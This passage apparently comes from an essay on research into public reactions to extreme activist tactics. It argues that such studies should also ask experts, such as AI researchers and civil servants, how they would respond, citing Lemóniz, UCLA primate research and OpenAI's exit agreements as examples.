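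Nearly all the participants were also members of the public. They are suitable people to study for a campaign about meat or petrol, which depends on millions of shoppers and voters, but a campaign about reactor design or AI training may depend more on a few hundred engineers, regulators and legislators' advisers. For example, OpenAI dropped its exit agreements within days because its own researchers cared about them, though most of the public had never heard of them.

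Experts might react to extreme tactics more calmly than the public because they can judge the danger for themselves, or much more strongly because they or their colleagues could be the next target. At Lemóniz, the technical staff refused to go back to work after the second murder. At UCLA, attacks that drove one scientist out of primate research led others to defend it in public. Experimenters can't threaten engineers to find out which reaction is more common, but they could easily ask AI researchers or civil servants how they would receive the same safety proposal after a petition, a blockade or a firebombing.
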